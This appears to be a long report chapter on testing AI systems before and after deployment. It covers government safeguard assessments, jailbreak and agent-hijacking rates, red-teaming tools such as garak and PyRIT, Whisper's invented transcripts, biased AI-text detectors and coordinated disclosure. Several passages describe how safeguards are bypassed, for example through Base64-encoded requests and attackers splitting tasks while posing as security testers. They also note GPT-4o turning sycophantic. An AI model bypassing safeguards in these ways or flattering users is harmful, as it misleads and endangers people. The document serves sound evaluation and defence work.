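The model was available through Moonshot's own service from the start, and the company planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until then. Publishing the weights makes checking possible but also makes the release decision irreversible. The 81% also doesn't measure how well the model would do after somebody retrained it on hacking material, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss. OpenAI had used about half as much of some biology data in training gpt-oss and found no clear effect on its biology scores, so developers can't assume that filtering works without measuring it.

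### Government assessments

Buyers can also use tests by governments, which have no product to sell but may have other interests. In September 2025, NIST's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, versus 8% for the American models.

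Differences that large are unlikely to come from chance or small scoring faults. But the announcement also quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and CAISI was evaluating Chinese models as a presidential plan required. A buyer has good reason to believe the 94% and to look for other evidence before accepting the general warning against foreign AI.

The announcement warned developers and consumers about the risks but set no purchasing rule. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Cisco's result had been in the news for most of that time, so evidence of weak safeguards had evidently not deterred many developers. A model that is free to download can appeal to someone who plans to add safeguards or doesn't need them.

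CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable to a Chinese model. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it. When a program developed new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted models. CAISI ran this comparison with only one malicious task and one way of planting it.

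GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI presented the request. The model refused most of 30 questions that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on a web browser's software. A supplier could report either result as evidence about "cyber safeguards".

CAISI acknowledges that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may apply to its hosted service, but tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. All its comparisons are therefore relevant to a buyer who plans to download GLM-5.2, but a buyer who would use Z.ai's service might see different results. The assessment also measured only what people could get by prompting, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

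Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute assessed the model before the weights came out and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs.

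The institutes called these results preliminary. They based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks, and the simulated network had no defenders and set off no alarms. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone gave it a way in, but they made no recommendation about the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Moonshot then published the weights. The assessment came in time to inform Moonshot's decision and to warn defenders, who could still use it after the release.

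### How long testers get, and which version they see

Outside testers often have very little time before a launch. The table gives examples from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from published documents and a person spot-checked.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
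| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week, with an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two pre-release versions |

All of these fall short of the 20 working days that the EU code of practice's drafters consider appropriate for most evaluations. The list may not be typical, because many developers don't disclose how long testers had. But short deadlines can leave a buyer with no outside opinion. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. In such a case, the lack of a complaint from Apollo doesn't imply approval.

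Developers often change a model until shortly before release, so giving testers more time can mean giving them an older version. Anthropic dealt with this for Opus 4 by testing several versions from different points in training and giving the decision-makers a report with all their scores. This makes it less likely that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed because one version happened to score poorly. It doesn't help with refusals or tone, which can get worse in the last round of training.

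OpenAI tested several changes in a GPT-4o update separately, and each looked beneficial. It later thought that together they had made the model sycophantic. The hospital should therefore test the exact combination of model, instructions, leaflets and filter that patients will use, and test again whenever any of them changes.

OpenAI also defends releasing models before every question is settled, arguing that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and learn what matters most to users. This is a good argument for a staged release of a model that the company can withdraw, but a poor one for publishing weights early or for relying on use with patients to reveal rare but fatal errors.

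### Developers as their own examiners

In all four decisions, the company that wanted to release the model chose the tests, set the thresholds and judged the results. The companies did seek criticism. For gpt-oss, OpenAI showed its methods to METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. It also published a summary of the three urgent ones it did not follow, which is more open than only naming the reviewers, but the reviewers could not stop the release.

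A company can also revise its own rules. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company released Opus 4 under Level 3 and said the model did not need Level 4, without having publicly defined Level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The reply may be accurate, but a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it.

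Developers also choose whether to run the most informative tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, of seven developers, reported a trial of how much its model helped people plan a biological attack. Anthropic's borderline result attracted scrutiny that the other six avoided because they had no trial results to report.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits in which outside experts would use confidential information to check a company's claims. Auditors would examine models, training records and documents about decisions, and interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, which still relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the whole company.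 At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say the top two aren't yet feasible.

An audit of the whole company could have helped with GPT-4o. Another set of attacks would probably have missed the sycophancy, but an auditor who asked which tests could stop a launch might have noticed that none of them measured it. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, because an update can make a finding misleading within days.

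Companies have legitimate secrets, and Anthropic withholds details of its weapons threat models to avoid giving ideas to people who might misuse them. Brundage and colleagues respond that financial auditors already handle confidential information, and suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. Payment is harder to resolve, because an auditor who depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. They therefore propose disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry, and researching other ways to pay auditors. They acknowledge that audits could become a formality and that there are too few auditors. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from mandatory audits, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

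They also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health care and defence. Test evidence would then directly affect procurement, which CAISI's warning about DeepSeek did not do by itself. A single hospital can't audit the developer of its chatbot's underlying model, but a national health service that buys for hundreds of hospitals might be able to insist on an audit.

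### What to watch after release

Suppose the supplier adds a filter, new attackers fail to get past it, and the hospital opens the chatbot to one clinic. Patients' complaints and ratings will be the easiest evidence to collect, but they will miss dangerous answers that patients like or don't recognise as dangerous. Someone who wants a higher dose may rate an answer that allows it highly. Pharmacists should also read a random sample of conversations.

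Besides dangerous answers, the hospital should record

- what patients ask about, and whether some subjects are much more common than in the test;
- how often the chatbot or its filter turns away an ordinary question;
- attempts to get around the filter, and new jailbreaks that people share online;
- every change to the model, the instructions, the leaflets or the filter.

It should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the chatbot. One confirmed overdose instruction could be enough to stop all advice about doses until someone finds the cause. A named person needs the technical means to restore an earlier version and the authority to act at any hour. OpenAI, for example, made its first correction to GPT-4o late on a Sunday night.

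A single failure is a reason to act, but it doesn't prove that the test was misleading, since a clean result on 520 prompts still allowed a failure rate of up to 0.57%. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would contain about six dangerous answers on average, and there would be 11 or more only about 3% of the time. If the pharmacists found 11, the hospital could conclude that the test had probably understated the failure rate in real use.

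The kind of failure can be more informative than the number of failures. If most of the dangerous answers concern children and the test had few questions about children, the test inputs were unsuitable. If the pharmacists find dangerous answers that the automated judge accepts, the judge was too lenient, and the hospital should rescore the saved test responses. If the chatbot now fails on prompts it used to pass, either the system has changed or the earlier pass was partly luck. Rerunning the old prompts many times on both versions would help determine which.

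A quiet first month is encouraging only if the monitoring works. The hospital can check this by adding 20 made-up conversations with dangerous answers to the pharmacists' sample, without telling them which ones. If the pharmacists catch only ten, they are probably missing about half of the real ones too.

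## Putting research demonstrations and prototypes to real use

The hospital tested its chatbot with its own patients in mind. Many organisations instead adopt a system that researchers built to demonstrate an idea, and rely on whatever tests the researchers ran. A demonstration shows that a system can do a task under conditions the researchers chose, but a product must also work for people they never considered, such as a patient who pauses for ten seconds mid-sentence or a student who writes in a second language.

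### How stated limits get lost

OpenAI released its speech recogniser, Whisper, in September 2022 as a foundation for further research. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) reported that they had trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, and that its accuracy and robustness approached those of people. Their main measure was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Near the end of the paper, they listed "complete hallucination", a transcript unrelated to the recording, among the remaining errors.

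In its model card for Whisper, OpenAI names AI researchers as the main intended users and warns that transcripts may contain text nobody spoke. It recommends against high-risk uses such as decision-making, and urges developers to test the model in their own setting before deploying it. It also concedes that it cannot restrict a released model to its intended uses.

Some developers will find Whisper elsewhere, such as in Microsoft's cloud catalogue. The entry there, *openai-whisper-large*, opens with a summary that ChatGPT wrote. The summary replaces OpenAI's recommendation against high-risk uses with advice to use the model "with caution", and it omits the warning about invented text. OpenAI expected that the cost of transcription would not be what limits surveillance, but according to the summary it may be. Microsoft tells readers to consult the original card, though a busy developer may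 not. A hospital that buys a finished product from a vendor may not even know that the product contains Whisper.

### Whisper in the consulting room

Nabla sells software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) describes how the company compared Whisper with commercial recognisers. It used 2,000 everyday sentences, scored by word error rate, and short sentences containing medical terms, which its employees dictated. For the second set it calculated

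medical term error rate = 1 − (medical terms transcribed correctly / medical terms spoken).

The table gives some of the English results.

| Recogniser | Word error rate, everyday sentences | Medical term error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| Whisper, retrained by Nabla | 10.2% | 19.6% |

Neither measure would reveal invented text. Suppose a doctor says "Continue the metformin" and the transcript reads "Continue the metformin and start warfarin". The medical term error rate is zero, because the formula counts only terms the doctor spoke. The word error rate includes added words but combines them with every other mistake. If 1.4% of recordings each gained an invented sentence as long as the real one, the word error rate would rise by only 1.4 percentage points, and nobody could tell from the total that the extra errors were whole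 sentences rather than misheard words.

The 1.4% comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which measured how often Whisper invents text. The researchers took nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and cut them into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each. Because Whisper's inventions tend to differ from one run to the next, they ran every clip through OpenAI's service in both April and May 2023 and looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the correct transcript. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips. In one, the speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

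Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful. The harmful ones included violence, made-up names and illnesses, and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!", which they counted as a false claim to authority. A doctor would easily spot that phrase, but at least 30% of the inventions would count as harmful even without that category. The true rate of invention was probably above 1.4%, because the method missed any invention that came out the same both times.

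Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses probably explain much of the difference. Stretches without speech made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the control group's, and longer pauses predicted more invented text. Once the researchers allowed for pauses and the number of words, aphasia was no longer a statistically significant predictor at the usual 5% level. None of the speakers was trying to make Whisper fail, but an adversarial tester could have triggered the same failure just by playing it silence.

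A rate of 1.4% per sentence can affect most consultations. If a 15-minute visit contains 90 ten-second clips, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, 72% of visits will contain at least one. That may help to explain why other users found so many. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, describe a researcher who found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. (Schellmann also worked on the Koenecke study.)

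By then, Burke and Schellmann reported, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool, which had transcribed about 7 million visits. Nabla erased the recordings, so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said. Raison and Humeau replied for the company in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that it had spent three years and $5 million on its own retrained version because of Whisper's known limits. They argued that keeping every recording would create worse privacy problems than it solved, and that the clinician who saw the patient reviews each note soon afterwards. They also wrote that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue in 9 million consultations. This is somewhat reassuring, but clinicians can report only what they notice, and a plausible invented symptom is hard to notice without the recording.

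OpenAI's position depended on how a customer got the model. In a statement included in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* (Fox), the company said its usage policies prohibited certain high-stakes decisions on its paid service. For the version anyone can download, it had only the model card's recommendation. A vendor could also argue that drafting a note is not decision-making, although the next doctor will use the note to make decisions.

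Nabla chose Whisper after OpenAI's warning was public but before Koenecke and colleagues' figures were. Those figures might not have changed the company's choice, since it already planned to retrain the model, but they would have been a good reason to add a test for invented text. They could have mattered more to hospitals, which could have responded by asking Nabla for a count of invented statements, and for recordings to check it against, before letting thousands of clinicians use the tool.

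### Speech recognisers since 2023

When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12. They credited an update, though clips chosen because they failed will usually fail less often on a rerun. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran a later version, large-v3, on 42 clips of an empty room and 600 clips of music. It still produced words for 26 of the empty-room clips and 97% of the music clips. People still download this version about 4.6 million times a month. Zolkepli had switched off one of Whisper's usual fallbacks, and many products put a silence detector in front of the model, so patients will not encounter these rates directly.

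Zolkepli also showed that standard test data can hide the failure. In AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube audio, 54.7% of clips made a recogniser fail in an obvious way. In GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but keeps only the stretches with speech, the figure was 0.41%. A vendor who tested on GigaSpeech could honestly report that invented text was rare.

Training a model on silence can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41% of short phrases present in the audio, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli trained a model on both audio without speech and computer-generated speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent, which reduced inventions on silence to 2.4% and raised recovery to 83%. A buyer therefore needs both numbers, just as the hospital needed to know how often its chatbot refused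 ordinary questions.

Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. This conclusion was too strong, because they had picked the clips on which Whisper had failed. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on difficult clips from company earnings calls. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips, and Whisper large-v3 did so less often than any of the Nvidia models. These rates don't show how often the recognisers invent text in ordinary audio, since the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. They also found invented text in transcripts with low word error rates, so a good score on this usual measure does not rule it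 out.

OpenAI now sells replacements for Whisper. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that one of them produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) advises customers to compare the old and new models on their own recordings and to check that names of medicines are transcribed exactly. Customers can also give the newer models a list of words to expect, such as medicines. This creates a new risk that listed words will appear in the transcript when nobody said them, and the guide advises customers to check for this.

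### Detectors of machine-written text

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, schools adopted another kind of prototype, detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote an essay. Many rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. People with a small English vocabulary also tend to choose likely words, so detectors can mistake their essays for machine writing.

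When OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023, it published the error rates on a set of difficult English texts. The detector caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a school checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, the detector would flag 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 human-written essays at those rates, so about three in four of the flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI had warned against using the detector as the main basis for a decision, and in July it withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy.

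Later that spring, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese website. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, so requiring them to agree would not have solved the problem.

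The two groups differed in age and probably in topic as well as in first language, so the researchers also changed the vocabulary. When ChatGPT reworded the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Some of that rise may be correct detection, since ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, but it had also rewritten the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those less often than before. The detectors were evidently responding more to vocabulary than to who or what had written the text.

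The same weakness helped students who cheated. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, and the detectors caught up to 100% of them. When they told ChatGPT to improve each essay with literary language, no detector caught more than 13%. With these detectors, a cheat who added that instruction was less likely to be accused than an honest student writing in a second language. The researchers strongly advised against using detectors to assess students.

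Vanderbilt University acted on evidence of this kind in August 2023, when it switched off the AI detector in Turnitin, its plagiarism software. It cited reports of bias against non-native writers and calculated that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before. Many teachers would not have seen such figures, because a detector shows only a score for each essay.

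The 2023 results no longer describe the best detectors. Liang and colleagues had noted that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old model even then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas reported error rates close to zero for one commercial detector, Pangram, and much higher rates for an open-source detector. A school in 2026 therefore can't cite the 61% to reject every detector, but it shouldn't rely on a low average error rate either, because the average may hide a high rate among a small group of students. It should ask for the rate of false accusations among writers like its own students, and for the detection rate on essays that students have tried to disguise. Even with a good detector, the school should talk with a flagged student before reaching a conclusion.

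### Published attacks in testing tools

Some software packages researchers' attacks so that anyone can run them. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes one such package, garak. Its *probes* send a model prompts meant to produce a particular kind of bad behaviour, and its *detectors* check the replies for that behaviour. Many probes consist of prompts already known to work. PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft, lets testers disguise a request, for example by encoding it in Base64, and score the answers automatically.

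With these tools, an engineer can run attacks from many papers in an afternoon without reading any of them, so a summary of the results can easily omit the threat model. An attack that originally needed thousands of attempts may appear in a table next to one that works the first time. Because developers can tune models to fixed prompts, Padmakumar and colleagues trained a small model to write new attacks for any goal that a tester describes in words. The trained model did better than the untrained version even on goals that were not in its training data.

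The hospital could describe its own goal to such a program, but it would also need its own detector. Some of garak's probes test for problems such as malicious code, and a chatbot could pass all of those while recommending twice the licensed dose.

It is less clear how much real attackers rely on published attacks. Kleinberg, Mozes and colleagues (2023) noted in *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to how the weaknesses behind these attacks affect real applications. They also mentioned WormGPT and FraudGPT, criminal tools built on existing language models. Someone who can buy such a tool may not need to jailbreak a mainstream chatbot.

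Company reports suggest that attackers prefer simple methods. Google reported in January 2025 that hackers had tried publicly available jailbreaks on its Gemini model without success, and that it had seen no persistent attempts to develop new ones. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that spies had got Claude to help them break into computer systems by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers. These reports cover only the attackers the companies caught, and may miss more skilled ones. Still, published prompts seem a reasonable stand-in for the teenager with a list from a forum, but to simulate a determined attacker, the hospital needs testers who will invent a story and change it when it fails.

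### What to ask about a prototype's tests

Suppose the hospital wants software that drafts consultation notes, and Nabla offers as evidence a test it published after the press reports. Nabla (2024) ran its own speech recogniser on the 187 clips from Koenecke and colleagues' study. Reviewers compared the output with the true transcripts in three passes and found no invented text. Nabla concluded that its model was "immune to the specific issues observed in Whisper". The hospital could ask seven questions about this test.

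1. *Which part of the product did they test?* Nabla tested the recogniser, but the hospital would use the finished notes. According to Raison and Humeau, another model checks each statement in a note against the transcript and what is known about the patient. This could catch an error that entered while the software was writing the note. If the recogniser had invented a symptom, however, the check would find that symptom in the transcript and might well approve it.
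2. *How similar are the inputs to ours?* The clips are about a sentence long, and in many of them people retell fairy tales or describe pictures. A consultation has at least two speakers, names of medicines, and long silences while the doctor examines the patient or types. Whisper often invents text when nobody is speaking. On the other hand, about half of the clips come from people with aphasia, whom many tests leave out.
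3. *Why did the testers choose these inputs?* Koenecke and colleagues had kept these clips because Whisper failed on them in spring 2023. Five other companies' services also produced no inventions on them, and by that December Whisper itself failed on only 12. The clean result is good evidence that Nabla had fixed these failures, but a different recogniser, or a retrained one, may fail on different clips.
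4. *How large a failure rate could they have missed?* With no failures in 187 clips, the 95% upper bound is 1.6%. That is slightly above Whisper's original 1.4%, and it applies only to clips like these.
5. *Who ran the test, and could anyone repeat it?* Nabla ran it, and said it was working to publish the code. Three passes by people are better than one automated judge, given how poorly automatic methods detect invented text. The hospital should also ask whether Nabla had used any of the clips in training.
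6. *What would the test count as a success that we would count as a failure?* A recogniser that left out half of what patients said could still score perfectly on inventions. The hospital needs a measure of omissions too.
7. *Who would notice a failure in use?* The clinician reviews the note from memory, and by default there is no recording to check it against.

The hospital still lacks evidence about how Nabla's product performs in its own consultations, though the answers don't show that the product is unsafe. The hospital could collect this evidence in a short trial. With patients' consent, it could record 300 visits and have staff who did not write the notes compare them with the recordings. They would count invented and missing statements separately and mark those that could affect treatment. If they found no dangerous invention in any visit, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate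 of such inventions would be about 1% of visits like those in the trial. The hospital should include patients who speak slowly or with strong accents. It should also stage some visits with long silences and noisy equipment, and report those results separately. Nabla lets clinicians store recordings when their employer and the patient agree, so the hospital could run this trial before it signs a contract.

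## What researchers owe when others use their methods

The hospital can question a supplier before signing a contract, but it will probably never speak to the researchers whose work the supplier used. The paper that introduced AdvBench did not propose it as a release test for a patients' chatbot, and the supplier could use it that way without asking the researchers. People disagree about how far researchers are responsible for what others do with their work. The answer affects how researchers should run a study as well as what they should publish.

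### Four views of responsibility

Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, discuss a paper that makes a good test case because its intended use was contentious. Huajie Chen and colleagues presented it in 2019 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They trained a neural network on published records of China's Supreme People's Court to predict the prison term for each charge against a defendant and, from those terms, the total sentence. They suggested that judges could use the network to check other judges' decisions.

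On the narrowest view, researchers answer only for their own conduct, such as how they collect data and whether they report results honestly. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument for this view: nobody can reliably tell in advance which discoveries others will misuse, so the law should forbid the misuse and leave the research alone. The prison-term paper has faults even by this standard. Leins and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues removed defendants' first names but left surnames and places, which could identify people from small communities. The paper mentions no ethical review. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still imply that the person was guilty. But this view doesn't address whether courts should use the network.

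On a broader view, researchers are responsible for uses they could have foreseen. This view has support in the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018), under which professionals should consider whether people will use their results "in socially responsible ways", and when misuse or harm is predictable, the best option may be not to implement the system. Chen and colleagues knew of the use because they had proposed it themselves. On this view, they should have asked how much weight judges would give the prediction and whether the network had learned the biases of earlier judges. They mentioned possible bias but did not measure it. However, almost anyone can foresee some misuse of an attack on a language model, so applying this view strictly would rule out most of the research that adversarial testing depends on.

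Others would place responsibility on whoever deploys the system. A court knows which cases it hears, can test the network on them, can decide what a prediction may influence, and can stop using the network. But the court would have to learn about the network's faults from someone, and usually only the researchers know how they built it. Leins and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning that accountability becomes unclear when so many people contribute to a computer system, and that people like to blame the computer. A judge could say that the network recommended a ten-year sentence, while its developers could say that the judge was free to ignore it.

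The remaining view is that all of these parties share responsibility. Each party then needs specific duties, because otherwise sharing responsibility can mean that no one is responsible.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done about the prison-term network |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | The data and the description of the system | Hide defendants' identities, consult legal authorities, measure bias |
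| Conference | Whether to publish the paper | Require a statement about the data and its risks |
| Funder | Whether the project gets money | Require an ethical assessment before paying |
| Court | Whether and how to use the network | Test it on local cases, limit its influence, let defendants challenge it |

Shared responsibility, divided this way, seems the most reasonable of the four views. Each party is responsible only for what it can do, and a failure by one doesn't excuse the others. OpenAI warned against high-risk uses of Whisper, but hospitals still had a duty to test a product built on it, and the warning would have been necessary even if a hospital had run that test.

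### Conferences, governments and funders as gatekeepers

When Chen and colleagues submitted their paper in 2019, EMNLP's call for papers gave reviewers no ethical grounds for rejecting it. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted the ACM's code of ethics in March 2020, and EMNLP 2020 was its first conference to apply the code, according to ACL's North American chapter, NAACL. Under ACL's *Ethics FAQ* for 2021, an ethics committee can recommend rejecting a paper, or accepting it on condition that the authors deal with a problem, but the programme chairs decide. ACL's statement adopting the code also encourages members to consider reporting breaches.

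Leins and colleagues welcomed the change but doubted that the association should be the field's ethical gatekeeper, or that it had the resources to do the job. The code is deliberately abstract. A reviewer can learn from it that research should avoid harm and respect privacy, but not whether a program that advises judges does either. A conference also receives a paper after the authors have finished the work, and can't stop them from posting it elsewhere.

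In other fields, governments have sometimes had a say in whether scientists publish risky methods. When the virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, the Dutch government made him apply for an export licence before publishing, and later granted it. Few people would want officials to license every paper on jailbreaks, though.

Funders can act earlier than either. Kaffee and colleagues describe a trial of an *ethics and society review*, in which a board examined research proposals for possible harm to society and influenced the final proposals. Ordinary ethics boards mostly consider harm to study participants, so they may offer little guidance on a new attack that involves none.

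### Malicious reuse and well-meant misuse

Kaffee and colleagues use the term *dual use* for the malicious reuse of code, data or models that someone developed without harmful intent. They exclude unintended side effects, such as a translation program that reproduces stereotypes about men and women, and work whose main use is harmful, for which their example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Their definition therefore covers a criminal who uses a published jailbreak to write phishing emails, but not a hospital that mistakes a good AdvBench score for proof that a model is safe.

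A 2022 survey of people who work in language processing received 48 completed questionnaires from the 256 people who opened it. Nearly all the respondents worked in Europe or North America. They were worried about misuse but did little to prevent it. Dual use was somewhat or very important to the research of 77%, and 46% thought about it often or always. Asked how they prevented misuse, 32% said they took no steps, which was the most common answer, and 23% said they tried to choose topics that seemed hard to misuse. Only 37.5% were positive about the support their institutions gave them. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire, so the field as a whole may do even less.

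Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into a checklist of eight questions. The first is whether the authors have stated the intended use of what they created. Others are whether anyone could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation, and whether an ethics board has reviewed it. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, object that researchers who study attacks will nearly always have to answer yes to the questions about harm. If so, those answers are little help in deciding which papers on attacks to publish.

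The question about intended use is more helpful, especially for the well-meant misuse that the definition leaves out. A criminal would ignore a plain statement of what AdvBench was for, but it might have changed the mind of the supplier who relied on the list, who did not want to harm patients.

### The survey of 80 papers

Lent and colleagues examined whether language researchers who study attacks follow the norms of computer security, a field that has debated such matters for much longer. They searched the ACL's online archive for papers on three kinds of attack: adversarial inputs, backdoors planted during training, and the reconstruction of private data. They chose 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 and checked whether each discussed ethics, mentioned misuse, reported coordinated disclosure, and provided working code.

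- 41 of the 80 did not discuss ethics at all.
- 37% mentioned that somebody might misuse the work.
- None reported coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing it.
- 36% had no usable code, because the authors gave no link, the link was broken, or the repository was empty.
- 97% included English, and only one dealt with a language that has very few resources, Tibetan.

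Researchers also disagreed about the risks of their work. Those who proposed defences often wrote that their work carried no risk, and some thought it impossible to misuse. Others warned that attackers could study a defence to learn how to get round it.

The finding on disclosure is less damning than it sounds, because many of the authors had nobody to notify. They had attacked small models they had trained themselves, or old ones such as BERT, which Google published in 2018. Lent and colleagues think Google and Meta could still have been told about flaws in models people continue to download, but a company is unlikely to repair a model that old. Some authors may also have told a developer without mentioning it. The more worrying cases are authors who attacked newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, and did not say whether they had told the company.

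The sample also leaves out security conferences, where disclosure is an established habit, and preprints, where many of the best-known jailbreaks first appeared. Lent and colleagues estimate that it still covers at least 35% of the security papers at the ACL's main venues. They cite a good example of disclosure from outside the sample, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published only after the company had responded.

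The survey stops just before the rules changed. Since 25 April 2025, an amendment to *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), first approved in 2024, has required coordinated disclosure for new attacks. The policy also requires authors who promise code to provide it by publication. Leon Derczynski helped write both the survey and the policy, so the policy does not independently confirm the survey's conclusions. Repeating the survey on papers from 2026 would show whether the rule has changed what authors do.

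### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds a string of characters that bypasses the safety training of the model behind the hospital's chatbot. A researcher following both the advice of Lent and colleagues and the ACL's policy would take the following steps.

1. *Confirm the flaw.* The researcher repeats the attack and records the version and settings of the model.
2. *Find out who can fix it.* Most companies that sell access to a model have a channel for reporting faults. For a smaller developer, the researcher can email the authors or use the site that hosts the model. If nobody maintains the system, a computer emergency response team, which coordinates responses to security flaws, may be able to warn the people who depend on it.
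3. *Report it privately.* The report explains how to reproduce the attack and when the researcher plans to publish.
4. *Allow a fixed time for repairs.* The ACL requires at least 30 days before the first publication anywhere, including as a preprint. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90.
5. *Publish.* The paper describes the flaw together with any repair, or tells users how to protect themselves if there isn't one.
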